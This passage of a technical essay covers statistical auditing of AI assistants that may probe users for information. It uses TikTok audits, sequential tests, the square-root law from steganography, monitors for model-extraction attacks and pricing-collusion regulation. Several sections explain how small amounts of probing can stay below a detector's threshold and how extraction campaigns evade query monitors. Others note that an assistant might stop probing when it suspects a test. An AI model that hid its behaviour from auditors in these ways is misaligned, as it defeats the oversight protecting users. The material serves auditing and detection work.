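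Outsiders can run this kind of experiment on a live service. Mosnar and colleagues did so in January and February 2025, when they repeated earlier audits of TikTok using pairs of accounts. Both accounts in a pair scrolled through 250 videos in each of four sessions, about a day apart. One account also did something extra, such as liking videos about food, games or pets, or watching them for longer. The other served as a control.

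The accounts that watched videos on their favourite topics for longer saw a steadily growing share of those videos. For the accounts that liked them, the share fell over roughly the first 1,000 videos and then rose above that of the accounts that watched for longer. Mosnar and colleagues interpret this as early exploration followed by strong exploitation, as if TikTok had first responded to likes by trying out other topics on the viewer.

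That would be evidence of learning about users, but the platform may never have recorded the likes. When the researchers requested the accounts' data under EU privacy law, the viewing histories were almost complete, but likes and follows were missing for most accounts. They were also missing for ordinary accounts used through the website, but appeared as expected when people used the mobile app. So the dip may have been TikTok's reaction to likes, or just the feed of an account with no recorded likes. An auditor should confirm that the system received each planted answer before interpreting the menus that followed.

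The results also changed with the measure. One sign of personalisation is that a feed moves from popular videos to obscure ones. By that measure, watching random videos for longer had, if anything, the opposite effect, since average popularity fell by 2% for those accounts and by 38% for their controls. Watching for longer had the strongest effect of any factor when the measure was shared hashtags. Location mattered a great deal under a strict measure of hashtag overlap and much less under a lenient one. In a test for probing, the equivalent choice is how to score information gain.

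Random variation was large too. Two accounts that behaved identically had feeds with an average hashtag similarity of only 10%, compared with 35% in the earlier study. One planted user and one control can therefore see very different menus by chance. The auditor needs many of each, including pairs that behave identically, to measure this variation. Scripts can also go wrong. Mosnar and colleagues noticed that some bots in the earlier work had spent less time on the videos they were supposed to like than on the others.

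A system may also treat artificial users differently. TikTok banned five of the accounts towards the end of the study and 15 more afterwards, and in Italy it banned them so quickly that the researchers had to give up. They suspect the cause was their proxy servers, some of which were not in the advertised country. A platform may show a suspected account an unusual feed well before banning it. An assistant built on a language model has more clues, since stilted messages or a client's announcement that they will never return may suggest a test. If the assistant stops probing when it suspects a test, the auditor will clear a system that still probes real clients.

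Planted users are more convincing when they replay real clients' histories than when they use invented ones. The auditor can also ask volunteers to follow the script from their own long-standing accounts, and check whether the volunteers get the same menus as planted users who give the same answers. If the menus differ, the planted users' results don't carry over to real clients.

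## When probing and the pursuit of acceptance produce the same log

An auditor who cannot run experiments has only the logged situations to study. In some of them, a system would present the same or nearly the same menus whether it was probing its users or seeking their acceptance, so probing can be mistaken for ordinary optimisation. The risk of this mistake depends on how much the two explanations' predictions differ and how many menus the log contains.

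### When long-run acceptance calls for the same menus

Suppose a floor-plan assistant chooses between the standard and open plans for new clients it expects to see again, and gives 91% of them the open plan. With the same noise as in the earlier examples, at least two different assistants would produce that percentage.

| Assistant | Weight on later acceptances | Acceptance given up per bit | Log-odds of showing the open plan |
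|---|---|---|---|
| Seeks surplus information | 1 | 0.2 | 10 × (0.22 − 0.10) + 2 × 0.53 = 2.26 |
| Seeks only acceptance | 1.48 | 0 | 10 × (1.48 × 0.22 − 0.10) = 2.26 |

The second assistant might use the higher weight because it expects some clients to come back more than once. A longer log would give a more precise estimate of the 91%, but it wouldn't help the auditor determine which assistant produced the log. To tell the assistants apart, the auditor needs other menus, where one bit of information increases later acceptances by more or less than it does here.

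Researchers who infer an agent's goals from its behaviour face the same problem. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) notes that two reward functions, the rules that score an agent's results, can lead to identical behaviour. Researchers then cannot tell them apart, however many demonstrations they observe. *Potential shaping*, for example, produces such a pair by adding a bonus whenever the agent's position improves and subtracting one whenever it worsens. Over a whole session, the bonuses add up to the same total whatever the agent does, so the best behaviour stays the same.

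A bonus for information can work this way too. Suppose a developer gives the assistant 0.2 points for every bit by which its uncertainty about a client falls and, when the session ends, 0.2 points for every bit of uncertainty that remains. If the assistant starts with 1 bit of uncertainty, it always gets 0.2 points in total, so the bonus gives it no reason to prefer informative plans. *Optimal policies for Bayesian olfactory search in turbulent flows* (Heinonen, Biferale and colleagues, 2022) used a shaping bonus in simulations of insects searching for the source of a smell. Such a bonus helps a computer find a good strategy faster and, in principle, doesn't change which strategy is best. So an auditor who finds an information term in a system's code still has to check whether it affects the menus. In the floor-plan example, the term would affect them if the developer dropped the points given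 at the end.

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) identifies another source of ambiguity. Behaviour depends on both what an agent wants and how well it plans, and the paper proves that nobody can uniquely separate the two from behaviour alone. If an assistant shows the open plan to a client who will never return, it may want the information, or it may want acceptances and wrongly expect the client to come back. Watching the assistant in more situations doesn't remove this ambiguity, and neither does preferring the simplest explanation. The auditor has to assume something about how the assistant plans, based on other evidence such as its design documents.

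Even if innocent activity looks like probing only some of the time, it limits what a test can catch. Suppose that in one month out of ten, a routine survey of clients' tastes fills the log with exactly the menus a probing assistant would choose. A test with a 1% false-alarm rate can then catch the assistant in at most 10% of the months when it probes. If the test raised an alarm in more than a tenth of the months with such menus, the survey months alone would push its false-alarm rate above 1%. Khilar (2026) proves this limit in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, a study of how companies might detect customers who copy their AI models. An auditor can get past the limit with evidence that distinguishes surveys from probing, such as a record of when the surveys ran.

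### When informative menus give up no acceptance

Suppose the catalogue also includes a semi-open plan. Clients who prefer open layouts accept it with probability 0.9, and those who prefer closed layouts accept it with probability 0.3. The predicted probability that a new client accepts it is 0.6, the same as for the standard plan. The entropy of the response is 0.971 bits, which falls to an average of (0.469 + 0.881) ÷ 2 = 0.675 bits once the client's type is known. Offering the semi-open plan therefore yields about 0.30 bits of information about the client's type, while offering the standard plan yields none.

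An assistant that pursues only immediate acceptance has no reason to prefer either plan. One that also pursues information will choose the semi-open plan, without giving up any acceptance. If it uses information only to break ties, an auditor who estimates how much acceptance it gives up per bit of information will get a figure close to zero, even though it is probing.

The auditor can instead test how the assistant breaks ties. To do this, the auditor finds every menu where two options had the same predicted acceptance but different information gain, and counts how often the assistant chose the more informative one. If it chose at random, 100 ties would produce about 50 informative choices, with a standard deviation of 5. A count of 65 is three standard deviations higher, and a count at least that high would occur by chance only about 2 times in 1,000. The assistant from the earlier examples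 that gives up 0.2 of acceptance per bit would choose the more informative option about 64 times. With a 5% false-alarm rate, a test on 100 ties would detect this assistant about nine times in ten.

A coin toss may be the wrong comparison, though. Many programs break ties in a fixed order, such as newest first, and if the semi-open plan is newer, such a program will show it in all 100 ties. The auditor therefore needs ties between many different pairs of plans, with the informative plan newer in some pairs and older in others. The predictions must also be exactly equal. With the noise in these examples, an assistant that ignores information would choose the semi-open plan 65% of the time if that plan's predicted acceptance were just 0.06 higher. The auditor should therefore use the unrounded predictions the assistant made at the time.

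Even a sound result rules out only the pursuit of immediate acceptance. If a new client accepts the semi-open plan, showing it again will succeed with probability 0.75. If the client refuses it, a closed plan will succeed with probability 0.80. On average, the second menu succeeds with probability 0.77, compared with 0.60 after a standard plan. The semi-open plan provides this 0.17 improvement without reducing acceptance in the first round, so an assistant that gives later acceptances any weight should choose it.

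To find evidence of surplus information gathering, the auditor needs ties where the answer couldn't improve any later menu, as in the experiment with one-time clients.

### When informative menus are slightly too frequent

Probing can also show up as a small excess of informative menus. Suppose the baseline shows an informative plan in 5% of menus, while the real assistant does so in 20%. The auditor can keep a running likelihood ratio of probing against the baseline, starting at 1. Each informative menu multiplies the ratio by 0.20 ÷ 0.05 = 4, and every other menu multiplies it by 0.80 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.84. If the assistant's menus follow the baseline, the chance that the ratio ever reaches 100 is at most 1%. The auditor can therefore check the ratio after every menu and raise an alarm when it reaches 100, while keeping the false-alarm rate at or below 1%.

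The expected waiting time depends on how fast the ratio grows. If the baseline rate is *p* and the real rate is *q*, the ratio's natural logarithm grows per menu by an average of

*D* = *q* ln(*q* ÷ *p*) + (1 − *q*) ln((1 − *q*) ÷ (1 − *p*)).

This quantity is the *relative entropy* between the two rates. It is zero when the rates are equal and grows as they move apart. For a false-alarm rate of *α*, the logarithm has to reach ln(1/*α*), so

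expected number of menus ≈ ln(1/*α*) ÷ *D*.

For rates of 20% and 5%, *D* is 0.2 × ln 4 + 0.8 × ln 0.842 = 0.140. With *α* at 0.01, the auditor needs about 4.61 ÷ 0.140 = 33 menus.

| Real rate of informative menus (baseline 5%) | Relative entropy per menu | Expected number of menus |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.140 | 33 |
| 10% | 0.0207 | 223 |
| 7% | 0.00377 | 1,223 |
| 6% | 0.00099 | 4,640 |

Halving a small excess in the rate roughly quadruples the number of clients needed to detect it. If each client sees 20 menus, detecting an assistant with a rate of 20% would take at most two clients on average, whereas detecting one with a rate of 6% would take more than 230.

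*On Stopping Times of Power-one Sequential Tests* (Agrawal, Ram and Ramdas, 2025) proves that no test can be faster on average if it keeps the same limit on false alarms and is certain to detect the difference eventually. The result also holds when the auditor knows only that the baseline lies within some range. In that case, the relevant relative entropy is between the real rate and the closest rate in the range.

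Uncertainty in the baseline can make a small excess impossible to detect. If the auditor estimated the 5% baseline from 2,000 menus, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 4% to 6%. An assistant with a rate of 6% is consistent with that baseline, however long the log. If better data showed that the baseline was at most 5.8%, the auditor could detect the excess, but only after about 127,000 logged menus. When the excess is small, improving the baseline estimate may be more useful than collecting more of the log.

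Agrawal and colleagues also show that the wait is longer when the auditor doesn't know the probing rate in advance and that rate is close to the baseline, although this extra factor grows very slowly. Their results assume that observations are independent, but menus for the same client are not. In Khilar's study, one monitor raised no false alarms in 960 test windows. If the windows were independent, this would rule out a false-alarm rate above about 0.3%. But they came from only 24 weeks, and traffic within a week is related, so the result rules out only rates above about 12%. An auditor should likewise count clients or weeks rather than menus when working out how certain a result is.

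### The square-root law

When the real rate is close to the baseline, the relative entropy is approximately (*q* − *p*)² ÷ (2*p*(1 − *p*)). If an assistant shows *m* extra informative menus out of *n*, then *q* − *p* is *m* ÷ *n*, and the total relative entropy over the log is *m*² ÷ (2*p*(1 − *p*)*n*). Setting this equal to ln(1/*α*) gives the excess at which the sequential test needs the whole log, on average, to raise an alarm:

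*m* ≈ √(2*p*(1 − *p*) × *n* × ln(1/*α*))

With a 5% baseline and a 1% false-alarm rate, about 21 extra informative menus in 1,000 can go undetected, and about 66 in 10,000.

| Menus in the log | Informative menus under the baseline | Extra ones that can stay below detection | Extra as a share of all menus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50 | 21 | 2.1% |
| 10,000 | 500 | 66 | 0.66% |
| 100,000 | 5,000 | 209 | 0.21% |

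This is the *square-root law*. A log ten times as long leaves room for only about three times as many extra menus, because chance variation in the count grows with the square root of the log's length. In each row, the excess is about three standard deviations. The figures mark a boundary, but an auditor may still detect a smaller excess or miss a larger one. An auditor who counted only once, after all 1,000 menus, with the same false-alarm rate, would catch an assistant with 21 extra menus about two times in three.

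The law also limits how much an assistant can learn from probing that goes undetected. If each informative menu yields 0.53 bits, 21 extra ones yield about 11 bits, while the 50 that the baseline would have shown anyway yield about 27. But if all the extra menus went to one client, the total count would be the same, and the assistant could learn a great deal about that person. The auditor should therefore also count informative menus for each client, and allow for the number of clients when deciding which counts are unusual.

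The square-root law comes from research on hidden messages. *Information Forensics and Security* (2023), a review of the field, describes it for steganography, which hides messages in ordinary files such as photographs. If the altered photographs differ statistically from ordinary ones, the sender must keep the total amount of hidden data proportional to the square root of the number of photographs, or detection becomes almost certain. Bash, Goeckel and Towsley (2012) prove a similar limit for noisy communication channels in *Limits of Reliable Communication with Low Probability of Detection on AWGN Channels*. According to *Covert Communication in the Presence of an Uninformed Jammer* (2016), both limits follow from the mathematics of statistical hypothesis testing. The law therefore also applies to counts of menus.

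Giving the observer more context lowers the limit on what can be hidden, but the limit still grows with the square root of the number of observations. In *Square-Root Law for Covert Communication with Warden-Favorable Side Information*, Ahmadi, Deppe and colleagues (2026) let the observer use all the side information it could physically obtain to subtract the public part of a signal. The amount a sender can hide then depends on the remaining noise. An auditor can do something similar by adding known filters and diversity rules to the baseline. If these explained most of the informative menus, leaving only 1% of all menus informative and unexplained, the number of extra informative menus that could go undetected in 1,000 would fall from 21 to about 10.

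Ahmadi and colleagues assume that the observer knows the level of the remaining noise. *From Classical to Quantum Channels* (ZivariFard, Wang and Ashikhmin, 2026) discusses conditions under which the square-root law fails and a sender can hide an amount of information proportional to the number of transmissions. One condition is that the observer is unsure what ordinary transmissions look like. The same problem arises in the audit if the auditor knows only that the baseline is between 4% and 6%. If the true baseline is 5%, an assistant could show 10 extra informative menus in every 1,000 indefinitely without leaving that range, which adds up to 10,000 in a million.

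The law also fails if a mixture of other signals can reproduce the ordinary signal exactly. Suppose an assistant knows only the taste in layouts of half its clients and only the taste in roofs of the other half. If it always tests the taste it doesn't know, it will show a plan that tests layouts in half of its menus and a plan that tests roofs in the other half. A baseline that chooses between the two plans at random will show them equally often too. Counting the plans can't distinguish these two rules, but comparing each plan with the client's earlier answers can, almost immediately. An auditor therefore needs to check whether two rules produce the same log or only the same totals.

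*Deceptive Exploration in Multi-armed Bandits* (Vurankaya, Milzman and colleagues, 2025) also finds a square-root limit for a learner that explores for private ends while an observer expects it to seek rewards. However, the paper limits how far the learner can depart from expected behaviour at each step, not over the whole log.

### Evidence from monitoring queries to AI models

The closest measurements come from *model extraction*, in which a customer probes a company's AI model with many questions and trains a copy on the answers. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* by Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) describes how attackers use earlier answers to design more informative questions, much as a probing assistant would use a client's answers to choose its next menu. The company has to decide from the questions whether a customer is copying the model or simply using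 it.

In *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, Liu, Guo and Dong (2026) tested whether a company could detect this from the overall mix of questions. Their detector turns each question into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It then measures how far a batch of 1,500 questions differs from batches of ordinary ones, and raises an alarm if the difference exceeds 95% of the differences between ordinary batches. The researchers tried it on 14 pairings of attackers' questions with ordinary ones.

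| Share of the batch from attackers | Batches that raised an alarm |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| 5% | 59.0% |
| 10% | 93.7% |
| 25% or more | 100% |

When attackers' questions made up a small share of a batch, they were much harder to detect if the batch was small, which is consistent with the formula for detection time. On five of the pairings, the detector caught a 5% share in 74.4% of batches of 1,500 questions but only 1.2% of batches of 100. A rival method did better at the 5% share, catching 70.5% across all 14 pairings, but it raised false alarms on 14.2% of ordinary batches.

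These percentages don't apply to menus. The detector classifies questions by what they are about and doesn't measure how much the answers would reveal. Attackers can also write any question they like, while an assistant has to choose from its candidates and usually needs some acceptances. An auditor with a full presentation log would have better evidence than this detector uses, including the alternatives to each menu and the probability that the assistant would choose it. But the company has a large collection of questions it believes are ordinary, and an auditor rarely has a log from the same assistant that is known to be free of probing.

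Liu and colleagues also measured detection when the reference collection of ordinary questions included some written by attackers. When attackers had written 1% of the collection, detection at the 5% share fell from 59.7% to 31.0%. When they had written 5%, detection fell to 0.3%, and 62.7% of innocent batches raised an alarm. A baseline fitted to a log that already contains probing could likewise treat probing as normal and flag innocent menus.

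Khilar studied a harder problem, in which an attacker divides the questions among many accounts so that no account looks unusual. Khilar developed several monitors using about a million turns from real chatbot conversations, then tested them once on 17 later weeks of data that weren't used to design them. In the copying campaigns, 50 accounts sent a total of about 1,640 questions a week. One monitor looked for groups of accounts concentrated on a topic. A revised version looked for accounts whose topics differed from ordinary traffic in the same direction, even if each account also sent many ordinary questions.

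| What the group of accounts sent | Weeks caught, first monitor | Weeks caught, revised monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Questions from a maths dataset | 86% | 100% |
| Half dataset questions, half ordinary ones | 0% | 57% |
| Real users' questions, with a larger share of maths | 0% | 4% |
| A harmless maths evaluation from 10 accounts | 87% | 100% |
| A harmless maths evaluation from 3 accounts | 88% | 34% |

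The monitors' target false-alarm rate was 1%, but the actual rates were 1.8% and 1.9%. Both monitors also depended on recent history being free of copying. When the copying grew gradually during the weeks used to set the threshold, the revised monitor's detection rate fell from 98% to 32%. An auditor who keeps updating a baseline from recent menus could likewise miss a slow increase in probing, so an older baseline is worth keeping for comparison.

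The third row of the table is close to the square-root case. Khilar calculates that if 1.48% of ordinary questions would be useful to the attacker, even an ideal monitor that knew which accounts to watch could miss about 51 extra useful questions over 12 weeks. The same number of questions from ordinary users would include about 291 useful ones.

Avoiding detection made attacks less effective in both studies, though not always. In one of Liu and colleagues' tests, attackers copied a model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. Choosing questions closer to ordinary traffic reduced detection at the 5% share from 84% to 70% or 78%, depending on the method, but also lowered the copy's accuracy from 76% to 67%. Khilar trained a small model on the answers that each campaign would have collected. Campaigns that evaded every monitor improved its maths score by at most 4.4 percentage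 points, compared with 10.4 for a detectable campaign of the same size. That comparison rests on one small model and one maths test. When Khilar used a model that could already do the maths and only had to learn the answer format, 100 questions were enough, and ordinary-looking ones worked just as well.

How much an assistant would lose by staying close to its baseline would similarly depend on its catalogue. Khilar's attackers ran short of questions that were both useful and similar to what real users ask. A floor-plan assistant might not have this problem, because the plans it could learn from are ordinary products that some clients want.

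The result for harmless evaluations may be the most relevant to an audit. Khilar simulated customers who were testing the AI model on a standard set of maths problems, and the first monitor flagged them about as often as it flagged copying. In another simulation, the company slowed down a suspicious group of accounts at random times to see whether its work moved to other accounts. This caught every campaign that moved its work, but it also flagged 82% to 98% of innocent teams that had backup accounts. In both cases the monitor correctly detected coordination, but only information from outside the log, such as the customer's explanation, could establish its purpose.

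## From a test result to an audit finding

A test can detect probing without revealing its purpose, whether the assistant's or its owner's, so the written finding should include only what the tests support.

### Three graded findings

1. *Informative menus.* "From March to May, the assistant's menus revealed more about users than the stated baseline predicts."
2. *Selection for information.* "The assistant chose some menus partly for what users' responses would reveal."
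3. *Surplus information.* "The assistant gave up more acceptance to learn about users than later acceptances repaid."

If the redraw test gives a low *p*-value, an auditor can report from the log alone that the menus were informative. This finding does not establish why they were informative.

To say that an assistant chose options to gain information is to make a claim about cause, so the auditor has to show that the menus change when only the value of the client's answer changes. The clearest evidence is that the assistant stops showing the open plan once it knows it will not see the client's answer. A log can support the same claim if it contains ties between many different pairs of equally acceptable plans. This finding amounts to probing, but an assistant that pursues only long-run acceptance can also meet the standard.

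To report without conditions that an assistant sought surplus information, the auditor needs cases where learning about the client cannot be of later use, such as clients who will never return. The auditor also has to rule out innocent explanations for what the assistant did in those cases, such as that it overestimated how likely clients were to accept. If there are no such cases, the finding has to be conditional. For the assistant that showed 91% of returning clients the open plan, the auditor could write that it sought surplus information unless the company values a later acceptance about one and a half times as much as a present one.

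| Results | What the auditor may write |
|---|---|
| No excess of informative menus, in a log long enough to reveal one of a stated size | No excess of that size |
| No excess, in a log too short to reveal one | Insufficient information |
| An excess over the immediate-acceptance baseline but not over the long-run one | Informative menus, consistent with long-run acceptance |
| An excess that disappears when the assistant knows it will not see the answers | Selection for information |
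| A preference for informative plans even with clients who will never return | Surplus information |

The verdict of insufficient information comes from *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (Huang and Hooker, 2026), which proposes it for audits of insurance prices. It keeps a company from presenting a short log as evidence that its assistant isn't probing users. Even a long log clears the assistant only of what the auditor tested for. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) points out that passing a targeted set of tests doesn't prove that a system has no weaknesses, though a single failure proves that it has one. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes that auditors attach a level of assurance to each conclusion, so that readers know how confident the auditor is and which assumptions nobody has tested.

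None of the three findings establishes purpose. An assistant may seek surplus information because of a plan to raise prices, a research project or a badly tuned bonus that nobody intended. Reading the code may not reveal the purpose either. Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, notes that some pricing algorithms learn to keep prices high although their source code contains no sign of an intent to collude. The findings also don't establish harm, which depends on what happened to users afterwards. To report that clients paid more because of their answers, an auditor has to compare the quotes they received, as in the experiment borrowed from ad buyers.

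### How often a flag is right

Suppose a regulator tests 1,000 systems, of which 50 probe their users. The test flags 80% of the systems that probe (its power) and 5% of those that don't (its false-alarm rate). It therefore flags 40 of the 50 probing systems and about 48 of the other 950, so more than half of the flagged systems do not probe their users.

| Share of systems that probe | Correct flags per 1,000 systems | False flags | Share of flags that are correct |
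|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8 | 50 | 14% |
| 5% | 40 | 48 | 46% |
| 20% | 160 | 40 | 80% |
| 50% | 400 | 25 | 94% |

*Euston* (2026) gives a more extreme example, a language model that flags false mathematical statements. If 1% of the statements it checked were false, only about 1.5% of its flags would be correct.

Nobody knows what share of deployed assistants probe their users, so an auditor can't calculate the probability that a flag is right. The auditor can report that a flag is 16 times as likely for a system that is probing as for one that isn't (80% ÷ 5%), and readers can combine that with their own estimate of how common probing is.

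A follow-up test helps a great deal if its errors are independent of the earlier ones. With the same power and false-alarm rate, it would flag 32 of the 40 probing systems again but only two or three of the 48 innocent ones, so about 93% of the systems flagged twice would be probing. However, the regulator would now miss 18 of the 50 probing systems instead of 10. If the follow-up uses the same log and the same mistaken baseline, it will probably flag the same innocent systems again, so an experiment on a copy of the system is a better check than another score from the log.

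### Several tests, and an analysis fixed in advance

Trying many scores produces extra false alarms. The simplest remedy is the *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the permitted false-alarm rate by the number of tests. With four tests and an overall rate of 5%, each *p*-value must be at most 1.25%. *Holm's method* keeps the same overall guarantee and misses fewer real effects. It compares the smallest *p*-value with 5% ÷ 4, the next with 5% ÷ 3, and so on, and stops at the first one that is too large. If the four *p*-values are 0.004, 0.015, 0.03 and 0.20, only the smallest passes under Bonferroni, while the two smallest pass under Holm. *Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads* (2024) used Holm's method to check its results on Meta's ad platform.

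Whether an auditor needs to correct for multiple tests depends on the claim. *Does preregistration improve the credibility of research findings?* (2020) argues that researchers need a correction when they base a joint claim on several tests, but not when they report each test as a separate claim. An auditor who would report that a system's menus are informative if any of ten scores is high needs the correction, but one who reports this only if both a redraw test and an experiment are positive does not. Under the second rule, a system that doesn't probe its users would be wrongly reported only if both tests gave false positives.

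It is less clear whether to correct across companies. Huang and Hooker correct for running several tests on one company but not for the number of companies tested, because each verdict concerns one company. That is reasonable for a company defending itself, but a regulator who publishes a list of every company flagged should expect the 48 false alarms and say so.

Corrections work only if the auditor counts every analysis that could have produced a finding. Some of these don't look like separate tests, such as trying several error rates for the acceptance seeker in a likelihood ratio. The auditor should therefore record the baseline, the scores, the weight on later rounds, the rows to exclude and the stopping rule before anyone opens the log. The stopping rule matters because, as Zhou and colleagues note, someone who keeps checking an ordinary *p*-value is certain to get a false alarm eventually.

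*CleanScore* (2026) shows how to make such a commitment checkable. Its plan for an audit of five AI models on maths problems fixes the analysis code with a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone edits the file. The plan has four dated amendments, and the paper separates registered analyses from later additions. An auditor of menus can do the same by developing the code on a public log such as ZOZOTOWN's and then freezing it.

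An auditor who has to search for patterns should set aside part of the log until the search is over. *Measurement Under Selection* (2026) describes a search that compares features of test questions with decoy features to find those associated with a language model's errors. Shuffling the errors removed any real pattern, but a search with 100 decoys still reported a pattern 22.6% of the time on one benchmark. Using 1,000 decoys reduced this rate to 9.8%, and also requiring confirmation on held-out data reduced it to 3.7%.

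### Who has to prove what

A statistical test starts from a presumption, and whoever disputes it must provide evidence against it. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) illustrates the consequences with a New York City law that requires bias audits of automated hiring tools. If the auditor presumes that a tool complies unless there is evidence otherwise, the employer has a reason to release as little data as possible. Reversing the presumption gives the employer a reason to release more.

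Huang and Hooker reverse it with *equivalence testing*. The regulator sets a tolerance, and a company passes only if the whole confidence interval lies inside it. For an assistant, the tolerance might be 0.1 of acceptance given up per bit of information, beyond what later acceptances make up for. Suppose an assistant gives up nothing and the noise is the same as in the earlier examples. After 25 choices between the standard and open plans, a typical 90% interval would run from −0.14 to 0.14, so the verdict would be insufficient information. After 100 choices, it would run from −0.07 to 0.07, and the assistant would pass. A very long log also no longer puts the company at risk, because an excess too small to matter stays within the tolerance however precisely the auditor measures it.

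The argument for putting the burden of proof on the company is that it holds the candidate sets and selection probabilities and can replay its own system. But an innocent company may be unable to prove its innocence, either because its assistant has few users or because it produces the same log as one that seeks surplus information. The burden is fair only if an honest company can build a system that passes, a condition that research on pricing algorithms has examined in detail.

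### The precedent of pricing algorithms

Algorithms that set prices can learn to keep them above the competitive level without any agreement between sellers. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) proposes that each seller show from its own data that it is not colluding. The seller logs the probability it gave each price, the price it posted and how much it sold. Without needing the source code, the auditor uses this log to estimate the seller's *calibrated regret*, which is how much more it could have earned by consistently replacing some prices with others. For example, a seller might have earned more by charging 0.60 whenever it charged 0.66. A seller with little regret passes, whatever its competitors did, because it was responding well to its market.

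The log shows sales only at the price the seller posted, so the auditor estimates sales at other prices by inverse probability weighting. This requires the seller to post every price with at least some small probability. A sufficient number of rounds is

rounds = 2 ln(2*k*² ÷ *α*) × (*k* × highest price ÷ *r*)² × (1 ÷ *π* + 1)²

where *k* is the number of prices, *α* the permitted error rate, *r* the regret a seller may have and *π* the minimum probability of each price. The test passes sellers with regret up to *r* and fails those with regret of 2*r* or more.

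For three floor plans, with an acceptance worth 1, *r* at 0.05 and *α* at 5%, the formula gives about 5 million menus if the assistant shows each plan at least 10% of the time. If that minimum is 1%, it gives about 430 million. These are worst-case guarantees, and an audit may need far fewer menus, but few assistants that design houses will ever show 5 million.

Calibrated regret needs changing for an audit of probing. It compares prices round by round, so it counts giving up profit now for profit later as a failure. That suits a regulator who wants to stop sellers from steering the market over time, but the auditor needs to allow for an assistant that would also fail because it shows the open plan to win later acceptances.

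Hartline, Long and Zhang's proposal has also drawn objections, some from its own designers:

- A careless seller fails along with a colluding one. Hartline (2026), in *Clarification of 'Algorithmic Collusion without Threats'*, accepts that a regulator may struggle to tell them apart and concludes that the rules must cover both. A badly tuned exploration rule, like Roblox's old default, would be in the same position.
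- A seller can pass by appearing to have higher costs. In simulations by Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, a seller with a true cost of 0.1 had an estimated regret of about 0.012, twice an illustrative limit of 0.006. If the auditor allowed for a cost of 0.3, the estimate fell to 0.003. A company could likewise excuse its menus by claiming to value later acceptances highly, so it should declare that weight in advance.
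- An audit of one seller can miss coordination between several. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Collusion with Competitive Marginals*, prove that when bidders coordinate without changing how each one bids on its own, a test of a single bidder's history does no better than its false-alarm rate, however long the history. If two assistants shared what they learned about a client and divided the questions between them, an auditor might similarly need both logs.

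Hartline, Wang and Zhang also relax the requirement that the seller post every price. For prices the seller never tries, their method assumes the sales figures least favourable to the seller, so missing data can't help the seller pass. They judge the outcome rather than the algorithm itself. A seller who tosses a coin to decide whether to run a colluding algorithm passes if the coin picks the non-colluding one.

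*The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (2026) suggests safe harbours, or legal protection, for algorithms that pass such tests. A regulator could offer the same protection to companies that design their AI assistants to be easy to check.

### Menus designed to be checked

The company can publish an exploration rate and draw at random from all the candidates at that rate. The random menus provide clean data for the baseline, and any further departures from the best-looking option need another explanation. At a 10% rate with the three floor plans, this loses about 7 acceptances per 1,000 menus for new clients, compared with always showing the standard plan. For clients who have accepted one open plan, it loses about 29, because the assistant's best option is now much better than a random one. Under Hartline, Long and Zhang's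 formula, a lower rate loses fewer acceptances but requires far more data.

Random tie-breaking removes the opportunity to probe when two options have the same predicted acceptance. The company logs the seed, the number from which a program generates its random draws, so that the auditor can rerun every choice. It should deposit a hash of the seed beforehand so that it can't try many seeds and keep one that produces the menus it wants. Exact ties are rare, so the company might count predictions within 0.02 of each other as tied. Choosing randomly between them loses at most 0.01 of an acceptance per tie on average. The loss in the next round is larger. When the standard and semi-open plans tie, always choosing the semi-open one would raise the next round's acceptance from 0.60 to 0.77, and a random choice gives up half of that gain on average.

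A company can also fix the candidate set before the client's responses arrive. This stops the assistant from drafting a plan just to test a guess about the client, a kind of probing that the redraw test would not detect. In the two-round example, the client loses nothing if the fixed set includes open, closed and standard plans, but if it contains only standard plans, acceptance in the second round stays at 0.60 instead of rising to 0.82. The assistant also can't draft a new plan for a client who mentions after the first one that they need a ground-floor bedroom. Allowing new drafts when a client explicitly asks for something would recover much of the lost usefulness, provided the log records the request.

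A cap on information gain per user is the most direct limit on probing, but it is easy to design badly. A cap of 0.5 bits prevents the assistant from showing a new client the open plan, which reduces expected acceptances over three rounds from 2.16 to 1.80. Raising the cap to 0.6 bits can make the outcome worse. The assistant can then show the open plan once, for 0.53 bits, but showing another to a client who liked the first would yield 0.21 bits more and exceed the cap. It would have to return to the standard plan, with 1.10 expected acceptances over the next two rounds, fewer than if it had never shown the open plan.

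The cap works better if it counts only the information a menu yields beyond what the most acceptable menu would have yielded. Showing a second open plan to a client who accepted the first then uses none of the allowance, and the assistant keeps its 1.32 expected acceptances over two rounds. Clients who give conflicting answers are still worse off, because another question would exceed the cap and the assistant has to fall back on the standard plan. Calculating the information gain also requires a model of the user's tastes. If the aim is to keep such models out of the assistant, a separate program should do the calculation and block menus that exceed the cap, without telling the assistant why.
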